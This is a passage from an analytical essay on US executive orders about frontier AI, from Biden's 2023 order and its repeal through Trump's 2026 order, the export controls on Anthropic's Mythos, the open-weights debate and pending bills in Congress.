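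The order's contents are mostly evidence against the claim that large AI companies had captured the process. Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith had both supported licensing, which would have made it harder for newcomers to compete, and Biden left it out. The reporting duties applied to the companies spending the most on computing, so the leading laboratories were the most likely to bear the cost. A company that had captured the process would also be unlikely to ask for the order's provisions on competition. These told agencies to promote competition, and the Federal Register text cites the risk that dominant firms might use their control of chips, computing power and data "to disadvantage competitors".

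Sinofsky also counted 29 senior officials with some role in overseeing AI and argued that only the largest companies could deal with so many departments. Most startups would need to deal only with the agencies responsible for their own field, such as health or finance. Still, if those agencies had all written new rules, large companies would have found them easier to follow than startups would, whoever had suggested the rules.

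### Did it hold back open models?

Ng's complaint was about the order's future effects. He wrote that it "isn't currently stifling startups and open source". The order did not ban open models with more than 10 billion parameters, although some of its other opponents believed it already did. They misread section 3(k), which requires a dual-use foundation model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters". The 10 billion figure has some basis, since NTIA treated models with fewer parameters as outside the definition. But a larger model also had to meet the definition's other conditions, and the order did not forbid anyone to publish even a model that met them all.

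In practice, a model with 10 billion parameters could not have come near the reporting threshold either. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. To reach the threshold of 10^26 operations with a model of that size, a developer would need about 1.7 quadrillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 2, one of the leading open models of 2023, on about 2 trillion. The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, used about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold.

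Developers kept releasing open models while the order was in force. Mistral published Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, about five weeks after Mensch signed the letter. It distributed the model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single party controls the copies. In July 2024, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the general threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, no model of any kind crossed that threshold until February 2025, the month after Trump rescinded the order.

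There is no documented case of a developer withholding or delaying an open release because of the order. Such cases could have gone unrecorded, since a company that drops a plan has no reason to announce it, and a startup that never raises money leaves even less of a record. But if the order had seriously discouraged open developers, at least one of its many outspoken opponents would probably have named an example.

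Narayanan and colleagues judged the order good for openness on balance. It included neither licensing requirements nor liability for misuse, both of which they feared. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot control what people do with them, so it could not safely publish them if the law made it responsible for every misuse. They also welcomed a planned pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers access to computing power they could not afford.

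They also worried that the reporting system could lead to licensing. If the reports were burdensome, some developers might deliberately keep their models just below the threshold, leaving the most powerful models to companies willing to report. The order also had no exemption for open or non-commercial models. Once a developer had released a model openly, other people could cheaply change its behaviour without reporting anything, so the government might not learn about the version that mattered.

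Horowitz and others were more worried about what the government would do next. Axios reported concern that the study of open models was a first step towards curbing them. NTIA completed the study in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, and recommended no immediate restrictions. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. NTIA said open models bring more people into AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers and let users keep their data private.

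In *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, O'Brien (2024) quoted Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, as saying that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier, whereas the report took "a more balanced view". The critics' campaign may have contributed to this change, but Davidson did not credit them with it. Their prediction that the study would lead to restrictions was wrong, at least under Biden.

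However, NTIA did not rule out restricting open models. It advised the government to collect evidence about them, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each kind of risk, and act if the dangers clearly outweighed the benefits. Possible actions included restricting the publication of weights and requiring licenses before release, though NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk first. It also warned against relying on model size. Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the order's definition but did better on several benchmarks than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was large enough.

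Both NTIA and the supporters of restrictions recognised that monitoring has a weakness, because nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them. NTIA therefore proposed watching the closed models, which usually gain new abilities first, and measuring how long open models take to catch up, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". If the interval is short, officials may have little time to act on a dangerous ability before it appears in a model that anyone can download. This problem returned in the 2026 dispute over open-weight models. NTIA also acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

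## How the order was rescinded and what followed

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as its critics had hoped. By then several of their allies had jobs in his administration or easy access to it. But Trump had promised to revoke the order long before most of them publicly supported him, and many Republicans disliked it for reasons that had little to do with the speed of AI development.

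### From Twitter to Congress

Suhail Doshi's offer of at least $100,000 towards a lawsuit apparently didn't lead to one, and nobody seems to have challenged the order's legality in court before Trump revoked it. The closest thing was a suit for government records under the Freedom of Information Act, brought by the foundation of the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. The foundation announced it on 26 January in *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024). It had asked the Commerce Department in November why the government had invoked the Defense Production Act, and had received no answer. The suit was part of a wider campaign against presidents' use of emergency powers.

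The critics made their legal case most fully on 21 March 2024, at a House subcommittee hearing on "White House Overreach on AI". Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), testified. He had moved to the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 tasks for officials, including 11 proposed regulations, and calculated that the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order. He cited Steven Sinofsky's essay and the Andreessen Horowitz letter, bringing arguments that had started on blogs and Twitter into the congressional record in less than five months.

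Chilson gave three reasons why the Defense Production Act could not support the reporting duties. Congress had passed it to help the government obtain goods needed for defence, but these duties would produce only "reams of filings". The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, which was then considering 78 AI bills. He also saw no emergency, since American companies were already ahead.

The argument that Biden needed an emergency to invoke the Defense Production Act is the weakest, because the government can use the Act's information-gathering powers without one. The argument that he used those powers for the wrong purpose is stronger, since officials normally use them to find out whether American industry can supply what the armed forces need, and Biden used them to collect safety test results on commercial products, with no end date. No court ruled on whether this exceeded his authority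 under the Act.

Chilson also explained how Adam Thierer's prediction about voluntary guidelines could come true. If a company claims to follow a published standard and doesn't, the FTC can accuse it of deception. Courts hearing negligence cases could treat the government's recommended safety tests as the standard of care. A guideline can therefore cost a company money even if no law requires following it. This was a fair warning about the order's longer-term effects. Chilson still accepted that the president could lawfully order much of the work, and thought some of it advisable.

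### Trump and the investors

Trump had already promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, where he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later quoted the platform's repeal promise against Trump.

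Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support for Trump about a week after the party's platform committee approved that wording. They said on their podcast that Biden's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and taxation threatened startups. In October, Horowitz said he would also donate to Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris.

After the election, Andreessen gave another reason. He said Biden officials had told him in meetings that spring that the government would control AI through two or three large companies and that funding AI startups was pointless. Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of those large companies, disputed this. No public record of the meetings settles the matter. In its July 2024 report on open-weight models, however, the administration praised them for reducing the market power of a few large developers, which counts against Andreessen's account. An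 official could still have said something careless, or something that Andreessen took for a plan.

### Orders 14148 and 14179

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders, including the one on AI. Many of the others dealt with diversity programmes, climate, immigration or the pandemic. Trump gave no separate reason for revoking the AI order. The revocation ended the order's reporting duties but did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under it.

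Order 14179, signed three days later, required three senior White House advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. Trump's order used the same statutory definition of AI that Chilson had criticised in Biden's order for covering too much ordinary software.

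The review changed less than this language suggested. The reporting duties ended, along with the unfinished rule that would have made them quarterly. The budget office replaced both memos in April 2025, but agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and take extra precautions with high-impact uses. After Biden's order, the Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025, it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and testing continued under voluntary agreements with the developers.

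The action plan came out in July 2025 with three more executive orders. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* describes the approach as more permissive but says it continued some of Biden's policies, such as speeding up the use of AI in government. One of the three orders directed agencies to buy language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", which conflicted with Guillaume Verdon's call for a "separation of AI and state".

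### How much of this was e/acc's doing?

Accelerationists and their allies had access to the administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for Trump's campaign, became special adviser for AI and crypto and was one of the three officials in charge of the review. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser on AI policy. The Republican platform had also complained that the order "hinders AI innovation," as the investors had been doing since 2023.

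But the repeal would very probably have happened without them, because a Republican president with no allies in Silicon Valley would still have had several reasons to revoke the order. Trump first promised to repeal it about a month after Biden signed it, and he linked it to censorship, not to startups or computing power. The platform objected to the order's politics as well as its effect on innovation, and Order 14179 called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden's order had a section on equity and civil rights, and in January 2025 Trump was removing such provisions across the government. Chilson and Americans for Prosperity had also made an argument about presidential power that would have applied to an order on almost any subject.

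*The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) is an account from inside Andreessen Horowitz, which had lobbied for the policy change and invested in companies that stood to gain from it. It describes executive orders that "chilled innovation", technologists who were slow to notice the danger, and a change of mood that it credits partly to China's rapid progress. China's progress does not explain the repeal very well. Trump had promised to revoke the order more than a year before he did so, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that most alarmed Washington, on the day he revoked it.

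China's progress explains the action plan, which encouraged open models, better than it explains the repeal. The investors' influence is also clearer in the plan than in the repeal, and clearest in what happened to Trump's next major order on AI.

### Trump's order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Some of Trump's officials began to consider rules much stricter than Biden's. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. The White House settled on a voluntary plan, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May in front of technology executives.

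Trump withdrew the first version of his own order at the last minute. According to the news site NOTUS, Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, had raised concerns about its effect on the industry. When Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, as Order 14409, the period of early government access had fallen from 90 days to 30. This is much better evidence of allied investors' influence than anything about the repeal of Biden's order, because it connects one of them to a change in a particular document. Other technology executives had also objected, so Sacks may not have been decisive.

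The main differences from Biden's order are clear from the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| | Biden's order (14110) | Trump's order (14409) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies developing very large models; owners of very large computing clusters | Developers of "covered frontier models" that choose to take part |
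| What triggers coverage | Computing power: for most models, more than 10^26 operations in training | A classified test of cyber capability, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models qualify |
| What developers do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners |
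| Licensing | None, but no clause ruling it out | None, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises it |

Testing a model's abilities addresses the complaint that computing power is a poor guide to danger, but it creates other problems. A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed 10^26 operations, but it can't know how an unfinished model will do on a secret test. A small company's model could also qualify, which was almost impossible under the old threshold. Since the test measures only hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify if it was bad at cyberattacks.

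NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nevertheless considers the test a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. The test can serve that purpose only if developers submit their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system would have gaps if major developers stayed out, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. Officials presented the voluntary design as deliberate. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports their claim that Biden had worked from the top down, whereas Trump worked "hand-in-hand with American industry".

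### Voluntary on paper

Cooperation soon became less voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress quotes Altman as saying that the company had planned an open launch but limited the release "at the request of the US government". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

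An official told reporters in early August that the voluntary framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not published it on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, calls the result "de facto licensing". His think tank leans left and opposes Trump on most things, but others describe the policy in similar terms. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer, that a Senate bill requiring approval for each release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Strictly speaking, this is pre-release approval and not licensing, since nobody needed permission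 to train a model, but it still goes well beyond a duty to report.

Conner calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c), though they contradict its spirit more than its wording. The clause bars officials from citing section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance, but not from using other laws, and the Commerce Department used export law. Biden's order had no such clause, and his administration never took a model off the market.

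On 29 September, after a run of AI safety failures, Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a one-page accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". The accord has already led to a deadline. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

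### Did the accelerationists win?

CSIS analysts read Order 14409 as proof that "accelerationists still rule the roost", since taking part was voluntary and technology executives had been able to delay and soften the text. They expected it to make little practical difference, because most leading developers already let CAISI test their models before release. Others saw the order as a reversal. On the day Trump signed it, Cameron (2026) took that view in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

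404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* calls Trump a "decel", the accelerationists' insult for someone who wants to slow technology down. Its subheading accuses the accelerationists of methodically shooting off their own toes.

CSIS reads the order's text more accurately, but 404 Media's headline is closer to what happened next. Sacks and the executives could get 60 days cut from a review period, but they could not stop other officials from using export law against a model those officials considered dangerous. "Decel president" is still an exaggeration, because Trump was trying to stop particular models from spreading while encouraging companies to build more data centres and promising not to "stifle" the technology.

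Andrew Ng had seen Biden's order as a step towards stifling startups, but he was fairly content with Trump's. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), written in the week of the signing, he called Trump's order "a close call" but a reasonable compromise, and thanked Sacks and Krishnan for their work on it. He dismissed earlier campaigns for regulation as science fiction, but wrote that "this time round, there is actually a legitimate risk", because attackers might use models like Mythos before defenders had time to fix their software. He preferred no regulation to too much, and compared AI rules to state laws that require hundreds of hours of training for professional hair braiders. He wrote this before the export controls were introduced.

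### Open weights again

Biden's study of open-weight models had led to no restrictions, but in July 2026 Trump's officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free, downloadable model that rivalled the best American ones. Officials worried about cyberattacks and losing the American lead.

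The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz signed it, as did Mistral and Replit, whose chief executives had signed the letter to Biden. Y Combinator, Meta and Microsoft also signed, and OpenAI joined an expanded list of signatories. The coalition for open models had grown to include Microsoft and OpenAI, which had both argued for licensing in 2023 and were among the companies its founders had accused of regulatory capture.

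The letter argues that open weights let startups and universities use advanced AI without paying for the most expensive models, and that competition keeps AI's benefits from being concentrated. It also argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. It never mentions China, although a possible ban on Chinese models prompted it. Unlike the letter to Biden, it doesn't claim that anyone has solved the problem of understanding how models work, and it acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

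Forlini was sceptical of the signatories' motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies like Replit save money by using the models. Amodei did not sign. He also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective, but he thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. The letter's weakest point is that it shows only that defenders benefit from open models, not that they benefit more than attackers. But attackers outside the United States could keep using Chinese models despite a ban.

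### What Congress has done

Chilson had wanted Congress to decide, but so far it has decided very little. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The most prominent bill on advanced models was the FRONTIER Act, which two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced in July with Democratic support. It would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, under uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

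By 4 December there were three main proposals, none of which had become law. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally backed this version.
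- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others.

Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into force. But it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or the "inputs" to their development, which include computing power. The draft would therefore allow the kind of cap on computing power that David Johnston wrongly thought Biden had imposed in 2023.
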